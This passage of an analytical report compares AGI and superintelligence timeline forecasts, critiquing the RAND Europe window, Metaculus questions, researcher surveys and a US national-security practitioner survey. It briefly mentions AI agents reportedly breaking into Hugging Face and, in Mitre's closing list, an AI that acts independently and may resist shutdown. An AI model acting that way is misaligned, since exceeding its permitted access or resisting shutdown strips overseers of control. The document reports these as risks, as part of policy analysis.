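The authors also cite whistleblowers, prediction markets and "independent expert observers" as evidence that similar timelines are plausible. The whistleblowers are AI company employees who warned about the technology's dangers in a June 2024 Washington Post story. They have less reason than their employers to promote the companies, but much of what they know comes from working there. For prediction markets, the authors link to a question on the forecasting site Metaculus but don't quote its date. Forecasters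 there can read the same interviews and test results as everyone else. In another footnote, the authors use the spread of forecasts on that Metaculus page to illustrate how uncertain the timing is.

Their citation for the independent experts is a Canadian Press story about Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize winner and professor emeritus at the University of Toronto. In the version Pique Newsmagazine published as *AI systems may make mistakes now but are quickly getting smarter*, Hinton says AI already reasons better than many experts expected it to by 2025. He expects AI to become smarter than people but gives no date for AGI. He spoke on a panel with his former student Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the AI company Cohere. Frosst expects language models to automate 20% to 30% of the work people do at a computer, but he thinks there is a limit to what they can do and doubts they will become smarter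 than people.

The authors also cite Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who collected expert predictions and found that timelines were getting shorter. Her collection helps show the trend, but counting it alongside individual experts' predictions risks counting some predictions twice.

METR's research on time horizons, published a week before the workshop, is stronger evidence because it measures what AI can do. Cass-Beggs and da Mota cite it on the growing length of tasks that AI can complete, but they do not extrapolate the trend to a date for AGI.

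*AI 2027*, which does extend it, came out in April 2025, after the workshop, so its publication could not have shaped the discussions. The report cites it only as an example of a scenario study, and cites Aschenbrenner on governments merging AI companies, not for his 2027 forecast. However, for the idea that AI could automate AI research, the report cites interviews with researchers by Leibowich, Jurkovic and Davidson, and Jurkovic later co-wrote the timelines forecast for *AI 2027*.

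The list contains fewer independent sources than it seems to. Most of the dates come from people at AI companies, the measurements come from METR, and many of the outside forecasters are responding to both. Together, these sources make AGI by 2030 credible enough to plan for, but they only weakly support 2027.

### One or two years, and 5%

Cass-Beggs and da Mota go further at the end of their summary, where they write that timelines to AGI and ASI could be "possibly as little as 1–2 years", which would be February 2027 to February 2028 counting from publication. They cite no source for this. The claim is also a weak one, since someone who gave AGI only a 3% chance of arriving by 2028 could agree that it is possible.

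Their main argument for preparing does not depend on such an early date. With so much at stake, they argue, it would be irresponsible for governments to dismiss the possibility or have no plans for it, even if the chance of AGI or ASI within five years were "only five percent". The 5% is hypothetical, not their estimate. It also covers either AGI or ASI, while their scenarios show only ASI. If AGI did not lead to ASI almost at once, the futures they describe could be much less likely than 5%.

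A survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers would have supported this argument better than interviews with executives. According to TIME, the researchers gave a 10% chance that AI could outperform humans at most tasks by 2027, if science continued without interruption. RAND took its much later date of 2047 from the same survey. Someone who expects AGI in the 2040s can therefore still accept a greater than 5% chance of it within five years.

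In August 2026, the Network for Strategic Analysis (2026) told Canadian policymakers that the exercise had "concluded governments must prepare now for human-level or superhuman systems within five years". This is close to the original recommendation but leaves out the word "possibility", so a minister could easily take it as a forecast.

Without probabilities, it is also hard to decide which preparations should come first. Cass-Beggs and da Mota divide their proposals into "no regrets" policies, which would help in most scenarios, and "necessary bets", which would matter mainly in one. Planners would normally carry out the "no regrets" policies and keep the rest ready. But the authors suggest that planners may need to carry out both as soon as possible, because AI could improve suddenly, and they consider the costs relatively modest.

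Some of the bets conflict, however. For a stall, the report recommends removing regulations that hold back AI adoption. For Precarious Precipice, it recommends international limits on overall adoption, if needed. A government could remove barriers now and prepare limits for later, but it would need to know when to switch. In the closing session, one participant asked which "objective measures and milestones" governments should track, and suggested deciding in advance how to respond when AI reached them. The report recommends setting such triggers but does not specify any.

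## RAND Europe's window of 2030 to 2040

The Canadian scenarios take place in 2030, but Cass-Beggs and da Mota do not estimate when AGI will arrive. On December 16, 2025, RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations published *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*. In it, Negele and ten co-authors estimate that AGI could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, "or potentially earlier", and devote a chapter to the evidence.

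In a 2025 speech, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, recalled that when the EU negotiated its current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050", but said that "we expect this to happen already next year". Negele and co-authors asked whether AGI could come soon enough that Europe should plan for it. They write that investment and institutions must take AGI into account if it could plausibly arrive within two decades, or by about 2045.

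RAND Europe defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work. This excludes physical work, and because the definition says "most", a system could qualify while still failing at many office tasks. RAND Europe also suggests that AI might reach human level first at AI research, then at other science, then at cognitive work in general, and finally at physical work. A superhuman coder in 2028 would therefore be compatible with a window for AGI that opens in 2030.

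Between July and November 2025, RAND Europe reviewed about 300 papers, reports and industry analyses, stopping when further searching added little. The core review covers only work in English. It is a narrative review, in which authors use their judgement to weigh the sources. A systematic review would normally follow a fixed search plan and might combine the results with a formula.

### What the forecasters had said

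For expert opinion, Negele and co-authors start with *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review in which Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization, compared five groups.

| Group | Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads of AI companies | January 2025 | Varies, often unclear | 2 to 5 years away |
| Published AI researchers | 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 25% by the early 2030s, 50% by 2047 |
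| Metaculus forecasters | Late 2024 | A four-part test that includes robotics | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2031 |
| Superforecasters | 2022 | The same four-part test | 25% by 2048 |
| Samotsvety | 2023 | AI passes as a very capable human under hostile questioning | 28% by 2030 |

Superforecasters are people with excellent records of predicting political events in tournaments. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project helped found Samotsvety, a small team of successful forecasters with a strong interest in AI.

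Todd finds fault with every group. Company heads have seen the next models, but they also have to raise money. The researchers said in 2022 that AI would not be able to write simple Python code until about 2027, but it could do so by 2024 at the latest. The superforecasters answered before ChatGPT came out, and some of their predictions about training compute have already proved wrong. Todd concludes that expert opinion cannot settle whether AGI will arrive before 2030.

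Epoch AI's 2023 review of forecasts for AGI and transformative AI distinguishes forecasts based on explicit models from those based on judgement. The model its staff trusted most, Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors", uses comparisons with biology to estimate how much computation AGI might need. Its estimates range from about 10^24 operations, based on what a brain does in a human lifetime, to about 10^52, based on the whole of evolution. The model then estimates when a developer could afford the computation needed, with a median of 2052.

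Tom Davidson's "semi-informative priors" model treats AI research as a series of attempts that have all failed so far, and does not use information about how AI works. The simplest rule for such a series, from the mathematician Laplace, is that after n failures the chance of success within the next k attempts is k/(n + k + 1). If each year from 1956 to 2022 counts as one failure, n is 67, and the chance of success in the eight years to 2030 is 8/76, or about 11%. But the rule also implies an even chance of success in the first year, which is absurd for AI, so Davidson starts from a lower chance. His model gives 6% by 2030 and a median after 2100.

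Epoch AI's staff weighted each forecast by how much they trusted it. The combined models gave an 8% chance of AGI by 2030 and a median of 2089, while the combined judgement-based forecasts gave a 25% chance by 2030 and a median of 2045. Most of the 44-year gap between the medians comes from models like Davidson's, which give a large chance that AGI is centuries away. Epoch AI warned that the combined dates depend heavily on the weights, and even more on the method of averaging.

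Negele and co-authors say the judgement-based figures are broadly consistent with Todd's review. This agreement is weak evidence because the two reviews draw on many of the same people. Samotsvety, Metaculus and the regular survey of AI researchers appear in both, and they carry 71% of the weight in Epoch AI's judgement-based average. Epoch AI's review also includes both Cotra's model and a personal forecast she derived from it.

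### Looking for a bottleneck

The second half of the evidence concerns whether anything is likely to stop progress before AGI. Negele and co-authors examine the three inputs to AI (data, compute and algorithms) and call this a check on the forecasts rather than a separate forecast.

Training compute for the leading models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given result every eight months, which is an efficiency gain of about 2.8-fold a year (2^(12/8)). Together, these increased effective compute about 14-fold a year. Negele and co-authors put it at "around 15-fold" because their executive summary rounds the efficiency gain up to 3. Training data also grew 3.6-fold a year, but including that as another factor would be double counting, because some of the extra compute was used to process the extra data.

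Fourteenfold growth a year is slightly faster than the tenfold in Aschenbrenner's trend lines. His best guess is that getting from GPT-4 to AGI requires a 100,000-fold increase in effective compute, which would take a little over four years at the fourteenfold rate. Another increase of that size, starting at the end of 2025, would be complete in the spring of 2030. Negele and co-authors do not make this calculation. Their growth rate alone doesn't give a date for AGI, because they never say how much effective compute it would need.

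RAND Europe's researchers accept that AI companies had used most of the good text on the internet by late 2024. Like Aschenbrenner, they think trial-and-error training could ease the shortage, but they worry that skills learned this way may not carry over well to other work. An assistant that has learned to file American tax returns may struggle with European ones. They conclude that data shortages might slow progress but are not a strong reason to expect it to stop.

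A shortage of electricity or money could slow the growth of compute. RAND Europe cites one projection that AI data centres will need 68 gigawatts worldwide by 2027, slightly more than the total capacity of Poland's power system. Companies had responded by reviving a nuclear plant, running mobile gas generators and putting chips in tents. Money might be harder to secure, since investors could wait to see whether one round of data centres is profitable before funding the next. The experts RAND Europe cites were still confident that before 2030 someone would train a model about 1,000 times as large as the largest of 2025. At fivefold growth a year, that would take 4.3 years, so those experts expected almost no slowdown.

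Algorithms are the hardest input to predict. Ideas may become harder to find, or AI may speed up the search for them. Negele and co-authors cite a theoretical study that estimates a 40% chance that automated research could compress three years of progress into four months, but eight researchers interviewed in 2024 disagreed widely about the timing and the speed-up. Negele and co-authors also extend METR's time-horizon trend. If the time horizon keeps doubling every seven months, they write, AI would complete month-long software tasks with a 50% success rate by 2031, which might be enough to automate much of AI research.

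This check covers the years before the window better than the window itself. Most of the evidence on chips, power and planned data centres extends only to around 2030, and the executive summary claims only that there is no sign of a sharp slowdown before then. Finding no bottleneck up to 2030 makes an early arrival more credible, but it does little to show that AGI will arrive by 2040 if it has not done so by 2030. Aschenbrenner drew nearly the opposite conclusion from similar trends. He thought that if AGI did not arrive during this decade's rapid growth, it might take much longer.

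### From the evidence to the window

The window appears in a short concluding section, after a summary of the evidence. On balance, Negele and co-authors "interpret this evidence to suggest" that AGI could plausibly emerge between 2030 and 2040, with a "non-trivial chance" of an earlier arrival. They don't give weights for the forecasts, show a calculation, or explain why the window opens in 2030 instead of 2028 or closes in 2040 instead of 2045.

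The window is therefore an informed judgement, and a reader cannot reproduce it as they could Lifland and Jurkovic's dates. Of the central estimates RAND Europe collected, only Metaculus's, at 2031, falls clearly inside it. The company heads expected AGI between 2027 and 2030, the researchers' median was 2047, and Epoch AI's two combined medians were 2045 and 2089. The window looks like a compromise between people who expected AGI within five years and people who expected it in the 2040s.

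The window's closest precursor is a remark by Negele and co-authors that Todd's forecasts jointly support treating "a 3–15 year horizon as a live possibility", which from 2025 means 2028 to 2040. The current version of Todd's review contains no such range, so the range may be their own reading of his figures.

Differing definitions of AGI complicate the step further. The researchers forecast when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people, which is far more than most cognitive work. Metaculus's definition requires a robot. If Negele and co-authors had adjusted for these differences, some of the later dates would have moved earlier. They explain at length that people mean different things by AGI, but only after giving the window, and they do not go back to adjust it.

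RAND Europe does not claim that AGI is likely on any particular timeline, and it accepts that AGI may need several breakthroughs that could take much longer. The executive summary calls the range "one plausible scenario rather than a precise forecast". Some of this caution is missing from shorter versions. A heading in the executive summary calls near-term AGI "likely enough" to deserve attention, where the chapter has "plausible enough". The page for a later webinar, RAND's *Is Europe ready for the rise of AGI*, says that AGI "may arrive between 2030-2040, or even earlier".

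The wording also makes the window almost impossible to score as a forecast. If AGI arrived in 2028, that would fit "or potentially earlier", and if it arrived in 2045, that would not show that 2035 had been implausible. The forecast would be easier to score if it gave separate probabilities for the window and for the years before it.

### The same forecasts in 2026

Many of the forecasts Negele and co-authors used were already old. They acknowledge that the superforecasters' survey and Epoch AI's review predate much recent progress, but their Metaculus figure was also about a year out of date. The table gives the latest dates for the forecasts that have newer versions. The Metaculus dates come from its own list of AGI questions as of July 26, 2026.

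| Forecast | Milestone | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system passes a text-based Turing test, a test of ambiguous sentences and a school mathematics exam, and learns an old video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | One system passes a long, hostile Turing test, answers expert questions, writes programs and assembles a model car | October 2032 |
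| AI researchers, all tasks | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| AI researchers, all occupations | Machines can fully automate every occupation | 2098 |
| Expert panel | AI outperforms top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Superforecasters on the same panel | The same | 2047, on the same condition |

Negele and co-authors used the harder of the two Metaculus questions. Its median forecast was about 50 years away in 2020, 2039 in October 2022 and 2031 in late 2024. According to 80,000 Hours, it had risen to 2033 by February 2026, up from 2031 a year earlier, and it fell slightly by July. Todd thinks the question is both too strict and too lax. AI that could do most office work would fail it for lack of a robot, but AI could also pass it without being able to carry out a long project or have a new scientific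 idea. A system could meet all four conditions of the easier question and still be unable to hold down a job, so that question is a poor guide to AGI in RAND Europe's sense.

AI researchers' forecasts have moved earlier in surveys run by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported the 2023 round, from which Pavel and colleagues also took their date of 2047. The next round took place in December 2024, but its results were not published until September 2026, too late for Negele and co-authors to use. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026), an article on a Hungarian financial news site, reports that the median forecast for all tasks moved from 2047 to 2042. The median had been 2061 in the 2016 round and 2059 in the 2022 round.

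The new survey shares some of the old one's weaknesses. Only 10% of the people invited replied, and the survey team thinks it under-represents staff at the leading AI companies, who now publish less. Respondents put the automation of all occupations 56 years later than the automation of all tasks, although an occupation is a bundle of tasks. The survey team cannot fully explain this gap, which arose from a change in wording and is more than five times the width of RAND Europe's window.

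The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives the latest dates of any recent AGI forecast in this report, but they need to be read alongside the survey's question and definition. In April and May 2026, the institute asked AI experts and superforecasters whether most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much as the human.

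The experts' median of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which they thought 80% likely, so a 50% chance by 2050 becomes 40% overall. Their 25% chance by 2039, given on the same condition, becomes about 20%. The overall chance would reach 50% in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because the medians of separate questions do not combine exactly. It also matters that the experts were asked what the panel will agree on. The Institute had to revise its first report on the panel and the post *Introducing LEAP* after critics pointed out that it had misdescribed the answers to another question framed this way.

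The panel's forecasts are probably too slow. In April 2026, the experts expected METR's longest 80% time horizon to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. The experts' median date for an 80% horizon of eight hours was 2030, but that is less than one and a half doublings from the Mythos result. Even at seven months per doubling, AI would get there in early 2027. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* also cites the Institute's earlier finding that both groups underestimated progress on three previous tests.

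### Whether newer evidence moves the window

The Metaculus forecast is now a year or two later than the figure Negele and co-authors used, and the researchers' forecast is five years earlier. Neither change is a reason to shift the whole window. The Forecasting Research Institute's dates are mostly after 2040, but they are for a much more demanding milestone and come from people whose short-term forecasts have underestimated the pace of progress.

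METR's data are stronger evidence for an earlier start. A working month is about 167 hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, so month-long tasks were just under four doublings away. AI would reach them in the spring of 2028 if each doubling takes seven months, or in the spring of 2027 if each takes four, as Kokotajlo now assumes. Negele and co-authors expected this milestone in 2031 and thought it might be enough to automate much of AI research. It could come three or four years sooner. However, METR's current tasks cannot measure horizons that long, and success at tidy software tasks does not show that AI can do most cognitive work.

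Other recent forecasts also assign substantial probability to AGI before 2030. In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was about mid-2029 and Lifland's was about mid-2033, both on a stricter definition than RAND Europe's. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November 2026 update from the AI Futures Project titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

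People inside the companies tend to agree. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a survey published by Anthropic, found that more than half of the company's employees think AI could handle at least 80% of their current job by 2030. Only 5% of American workers expect the same of their own jobs. Anthropic's staff know more about what is coming, but they also do the kind of work AI is best at and have a stake in its success.

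AI researchers also gave early dates in an October 2026 poll by the news outlet Cybernews. Of the 103 respondents, 22% thought AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five, according to the Romanian site Playtech in *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, so the median answer falls between 2029 and 2031. The sample is small, and more than half of the respondents also said that AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough, which is hard to reconcile with such early dates.

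In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander defines AGI much as RAND Europe does, as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, gives a 25% chance that it arrives by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. His median is inside RAND Europe's window, but if his probability rises steadily between those dates, only about a third of it falls there, with about a third before 2030 and a third later or never.

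The newer evidence supports widening the window more than moving it earlier. The start could reasonably move to 2028, because the trend that Negele and co-authors relied on has run ahead of their projection. The end should probably move to the mid-2040s, since researchers still put the date of even odds at 2042 and nothing in the review of bottlenecks favours 2040 over 2045. Some forecasters now consider arrival before 2030 more likely than not, but the window covers that only with the phrase "or potentially earlier", which a reader who remembers only the two years will miss.

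This would not change what Negele and co-authors recommend. Their case for an expert report depends on AGI being plausible by about 2045, so it would be just as strong with a window of 2028 to 2045. The date would matter more for later decisions, such as how soon Europe must have its own data centres. Centre for Future Generations' *AI preparedness* hedges against that uncertainty with twenty policies chosen to work across five futures, from a plateau in AI progress to AI that automates its own improvement. Two of the RAND Europe authors, Daan Juijn and Michiel Bakker, have also chosen a single year, in *Europe 2031*, written with van Baarsen and colleagues. It opens in Washington in March 2031 and tells the story of a Europe that got AI wrong.

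## What national-security practitioners expect

RAND Europe based its window mostly on forecasts by AI researchers, company heads, and professional and amateur forecasters. The officials who would have to act on such forecasts have seldom published their own. In September 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, released a survey of their forecasts. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma et al., 2026) reports a median of 2032 for AGI and 2038 for the move from AGI to ASI.

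The survey is part of the AI Risk Barometer, a project whose name refers to the physicist Arthur Compton, who in 1942 had to estimate the odds that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. IST wanted to know how policymakers weigh the risk of losing control of advanced AI against its benefits. Only a small part of the questionnaire, which had more than 70 questions, dealt with the dates for AGI and ASI.

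### Who answered

IST sent 350 invitations and received 111 completed surveys between April 30 and July 15, 2026. Most respondents (87%) worked or had worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service. Nearly half of these had served in the Department of Defense and a third in the Executive Office of the President. They included former under secretaries and retired generals.

Officials filled only about a third of the places in RAND's Robot Insurgency games, so the survey is better evidence of what people with government experience believe. The Forecasting Research Institute advised on the questions, and two of the four authors work there. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) reports that one of the two, Bridget Williams, said at the launch that her institute had found this group very difficult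 to reach. RAND's Jim Mitre gave the keynote.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues defined an "AGI-like" system as one with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains, and an "ASI-like" system as one that significantly surpasses humans in all domains. "All domains" is stricter than the "most" in RAND Europe's definition. But "human-level" could mean the level of a competent adult or a leading specialist, and the definition allows for different degrees of autonomy. One respondent may have pictured a system that answers any question well, while another pictured one that can run a laboratory unsupervised.

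### Three years from each respondent

For each milestone, respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of arrival. The median 50% year for AGI was 2032. In total, 63% of respondents gave a 50% year of 2032 or earlier, and 80% gave 2035 or earlier. These figures are shares of respondents, not the probability of AGI by those years, because each respondent saw only an even chance of AGI by the 50% year they gave.

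The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) has itself confused the probability that respondents gave an outcome with the share of respondents who expected it. Asked how likely it was that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, respondents gave a median probability of 33%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%. IST's press release for the survey, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), reported that 33% of respondents expected this to happen. At the launch, lead author Mariami Tkeshelashvili said respondents were "very confident" that it would, which is hard to reconcile with a median of 33%.

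The press release also gives the median year by which respondents thought AGI was 90% likely to have arrived. It was 2040, which is remarkably early for near-certainty. The Kokotajlo forecast that Ord describes has a median of 2030, two years before the practitioners', but its 80% interval runs past 2050. In December 2025 Lifland's median for the automated coder was in 2032, and the AI Futures Project gives his 90th percentile as 2085. An automated coder should arrive before AGI, so his 90th percentile for AGI would presumably have been no earlier. The typical practitioner's median is about as early as these forecasters', but the practitioner thinks it much less likely that AGI will take several decades.

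This second difference could matter more for planning than the first. A department that accepted the practitioners' dates would see a one-in-ten chance that AGI won't exist in 2041 and might feel safe not planning for that case, while one that accepted Lifland's dates would keep a serious plan for it.

Some respondents may not have thought in percentiles. Seventeen gave years in an impossible order, such as a 90% year earlier than their 50% year. For those 17, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues kept the middle year and discarded the other two, so the 2040 figure rests on at most 94 people. Two more respondents gave their years in exactly reverse order, and the researchers swapped them back. The researchers also call the middle year a "best guess". Anyone who took that to mean the single most likely year probably named a year earlier than their median.

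The form of the question can also affect the answers. The AI Futures Project notes that AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave very different forecasts depending on whether they were given a year and asked for a probability, or given a probability and asked for a year. IST used only the second form.

### Five years, six years or never

The median year for ASI is six years after the median year for AGI, but the median gap between them is five years. The first figure is the difference between two medians, while the second is the median of the respondents' individual gaps. Three invented respondents show how the two can differ.

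| | AGI | ASI | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| First respondent | 2030 | 2038 | 8 |
| Second respondent | 2032 | 2037 | 5 |
| Third respondent | 2035 | 2040 | 5 |
| Median | 2032 | 2038 | 5 |

The median dates for AGI and ASI come from different people, so the gap between the two dates doesn't match what any of the three expects.

The two results may also differ because the researchers counted some respondents in one calculation but not the other. Twenty respondents said that the move from AGI to ASI would never happen. They have no gap to report, but they could still count towards the median date, as people whose date is later than everyone else's. The survey's appendix on data cleaning covers disordered years, invalid probabilities and faulty rankings, but does not explain how the researchers counted "never".

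Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that 81% expected ASI within ten years of AGI, but this figure probably leaves out the people who said "never". If it covered all 111 respondents, 90 of them would have expected ASI within a decade of AGI. Only 91 gave a date at all, so all but one of them would have had to expect it that soon. If the 81% covers only those 91, it represents about 74 people, or two-thirds of all respondents.

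If the median of 2038 also excludes these twenty people, as few as 46 people, or 41% of the sample, expected ASI by that year. Counting the twenty as later than any date would probably move the median past 2038, though the published figures don't show by how much. Nearly a fifth of this group rejects the premise of the three Canadian scenarios that have ASI in 2030, and a summary that gives only the median would omit their view.

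### Warning signs and a slow establishment

Respondents were split on whether reliable warning signs would come before AGI, with 39% confident, 39% sceptical and only 5% very confident. Some of those who expected signs doubted that they would help, because the government has no agreed process for turning a warning into a decision. An official could be fairly sure that AGI will arrive in the early 2030s and still expect no warning before a company announces it.

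Respondents agreed more about how well the national-security community understands AI, at least in their written comments. When asked to name the most significant gap in that understanding, they most often mentioned the pace of progress. "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," one wrote. Another said of colleagues, "They think they have time to act, react, and plan." Others said that the government trails the technology by months and that officials are only now starting conversations that specialists had years ago.

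Tkeshelashvili and colleagues call this agreement near-universal, which is too strong because the question presupposed a gap, answering it was optional, and they give no count of how many people mentioned pace. By contrast, one respondent thought leaders overestimate AI's current and near-term abilities and underestimate how hard it is to fit language models into military equipment. Several others said that current systems make too many errors to rely on without close human checking.

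If the respondents are right that most of their colleagues underestimate AI, those colleagues would probably have given later dates for AGI than the survey's median of 2032. The survey would then reflect the views of people trying to speed up the national-security establishment, and its median would be a poor guide to the assumptions in departments' current plans.

### The respondents who reject the question

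A few respondents objected to AGI and ASI as concepts. One wrote that neither was useful for making policy. Another thought the government could improve its capabilities without judging how likely AGI is. Others said that companies define AGI to suit themselves and will keep adjusting the definition to attract investment.

Mitre and Predd at RAND avoid giving a date for AGI but still want governments to prepare for it. The dissenting respondents would drop AGI from the discussion and plan around what particular systems can do. That works well for many decisions. For example, a navy choosing software to find faults in its networks needs to know how well the software finds them, not when AGI will arrive. The approach works less well for deciding how many analysts to recruit for thirty-year careers, because the main uncertainty is whether AI will be able to do all of their work.

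Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe this group as a vocal minority but don't say how large it is. It is also unclear how its members answered when asked for dates. Some may have given years for a milestone they consider meaningless, and the medians would then include those years.

### Are the dates close to the forecasters'?

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that their timelines "sit close to the professional forecasting community's predictions", citing the AI Futures Model and Metaculus's question on "weakly general AI".

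The Metaculus question is a bad match. Its median in July 2026 was August 2028, about four years before the practitioners' date, and a system could satisfy it with a few written tests and an old video game, Montezuma's Revenge. A trader on the betting site Manifold who bet against *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* cited the game and the rule that one unified system must pass everything. Neither requirement has much to do with human-level ability in all domains.

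Metaculus's harder question, with a median forecast of October 2032, would have supported the argument better. But it still concerns a different milestone, and Todd of 80,000 Hours considers it both too strict and too lax. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies the Metaculus criteria and specifies a two-hour conversation, using text, images and audio, in which judges try to identify the machine.

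Metaculus's forecasters disagree about superintelligence. In a February 2025 copy of Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, the median for weak AGI was October 2027, and a related question put the first superintelligence 42 months after weak AGI. Together, these forecasts put superintelligence in spring 2031, over a year before the July 2032 median for the harder AGI question at the time. This calculation is rough, and different people may have answered each question, but there is no single Metaculus timeline to compare with the practitioners' expectations.

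The AI Futures Model is a fairer comparison. It requires AGI to match top human experts, and the practitioners' 2032 falls between the medians that Kokotajlo (mid-2029) and Lifland (mid-2033) gave for it in April 2026. But if practitioners were picturing ordinary human competence, they were dating an easier milestone and would expect expert-level AGI later than this comparison suggests.

The two groups differ more clearly over how soon ASI would follow AGI. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project reported that Lifland saw a 60% chance of ASI within three years of an automated coder. The practitioners' median gap is five years, counted from AGI, which comes later than an automated coder. A government that believed the practitioners would expect several years after AGI to prepare for ASI, but on Lifland's view it might have almost none.

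Being close to this model's dates is also weak support, because those dates change so easily. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that one setting, which controls whether METR's time horizon grows faster than exponentially, could change the model's date for an automated coder from 2028 to 2049. People who agree on 2032 may also expect very different things to happen that year. It has been given as the date for human-level AI in all domains, for the almost complete automation of AI research (in METR's title), and for the automation of coding (in Lifland's December 2025 forecast).

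The comparison omits the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, whose members perhaps have the best claim to be called professional forecasters. The institute, which helped write IST's survey, surveyed its panel between April 20 and May 11, 2026, while IST was collecting its first answers. The panel's conditional medians, 2047 and 2050, are at least fifteen years later than the practitioners' dates. They don't refute those dates, because they are for a more demanding milestone and may well be too late. But any claim that practitioners and forecasters broadly agree should mention them.

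National-security practitioners and AI-safety forecasters are not very separate groups, which weakens Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' interpretation of the overlap as a sign that AI has made a leap large enough for separate groups to notice. Of the survey's respondents, 85% work on AI's risks and opportunities as part of their job, and they have probably read some of the forecasts their answers resemble. Several complained that the government depends on AI companies for its information and struggles to tell promotion from technical fact. If the respondents have the same problem, their 2032 estimate may come partly from the companies.

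### Who was missing, and who paid

IST recruited participants through its professional networks and asked them to suggest others, without trying to draw a representative sample. About 93% of respondents had already engaged with AI policy, risk or strategy, and more than half of those with government experience listed technology or technology policy as an area of expertise. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that the sample probably over-represents people who consider AI an important issue. Cybersecurity Dive calls the report a high-quality snapshot of the expectations "driving AI policy conversations". That is a good description, provided readers don't assume that the people driving those conversations represent the whole national-security establishment.

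This kind of selection probably makes the dates earlier. An official who thinks AGI is fifty years away has little reason to specialize in it, or to spend 30 to 50 minutes on a questionnaire, even for the $150 that IST offered. A commenter raised the same problem with the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, arguing that people who expect AGI to be far off are less likely to become AI-safety leaders.

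The missing answers could be enough to move the median past 2032. Assuming all 111 respondents answered the AGI question, about 70 of them named 2032 or earlier. Another 239 invitations produced no completed survey. If 40% of those people would have named 2032 or earlier, the share would fall from 63% of respondents to 47% of everyone invited. The 40% is only an illustration, and the true figure could be higher or lower. IST also invited only people based in the United States, so the survey doesn't show what officials in Ottawa or Brussels expect.

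The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, funded the survey. IST states that its funders do not determine its conclusions. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. The survey report cites this statement as one sign of growing support for limits on AI, but names the institute as the statement's source only in a footnote. The report also thanks a member of the Future of Life Institute's staff, who spoke at the launch and called the findings a "wake up call" in the press release.

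Nothing published about the survey suggests that this connection affected the dates. Early dates can also serve causes other than the funder's, since Aschenbrenner used one to argue for a faster American effort. The funder's interest is easier to see in the press release's opening claim that a majority of national-security experts put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate. That majority is 61% of the 56 people who gave definite answers to both relevant questions, which is about 34 people, or 31% of all participants.

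The forecasts may also be outdated. IST opened the survey just after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos and closed it before the public learned that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Tkeshelashvili said that many respondents had revised their predictions in the preceding months, yet the published medians combine answers given up to eleven weeks apart. She describes the results as a baseline. Surveying the same people again would be more informative than the first round, because the sample's biases would affect both rounds in much the same way and the change between them would be easier to trust.

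## Whether to plan without an arrival date

One practitioner in the Institute for Security and Technology's survey thought the US government could improve its capabilities without judging how likely AGI is. Researchers at RAND consider AGI credible enough to plan for, and they similarly argue that officials can do much of the planning without knowing when it will arrive. How much officials can do without a date depends largely on how long the preparations take.

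### The case for leaving the date out

Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, put the argument to a US Senate subcommittee in March 2025, drawing on a paper he had written with Predd. Nobody knows how fast AGI will emerge, he said, but its emergence is plausible and the consequences would be profound, so the national-security community should plan for it. He asked what the government would do if a company announced a model that could match a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1% of human programmers. He expects AGI to raise five problems:

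1. A sudden "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack that leaves an enemy unable to retaliate in kind.
2. A shift in the balance of power towards states that adopt AGI well, even if others built it first.
3. Help for nonexperts who want to make dangerous weapons.
4. An AI that acts independently and may resist human efforts to shut it down.
5. Instability while countries and companies race to build AGI.

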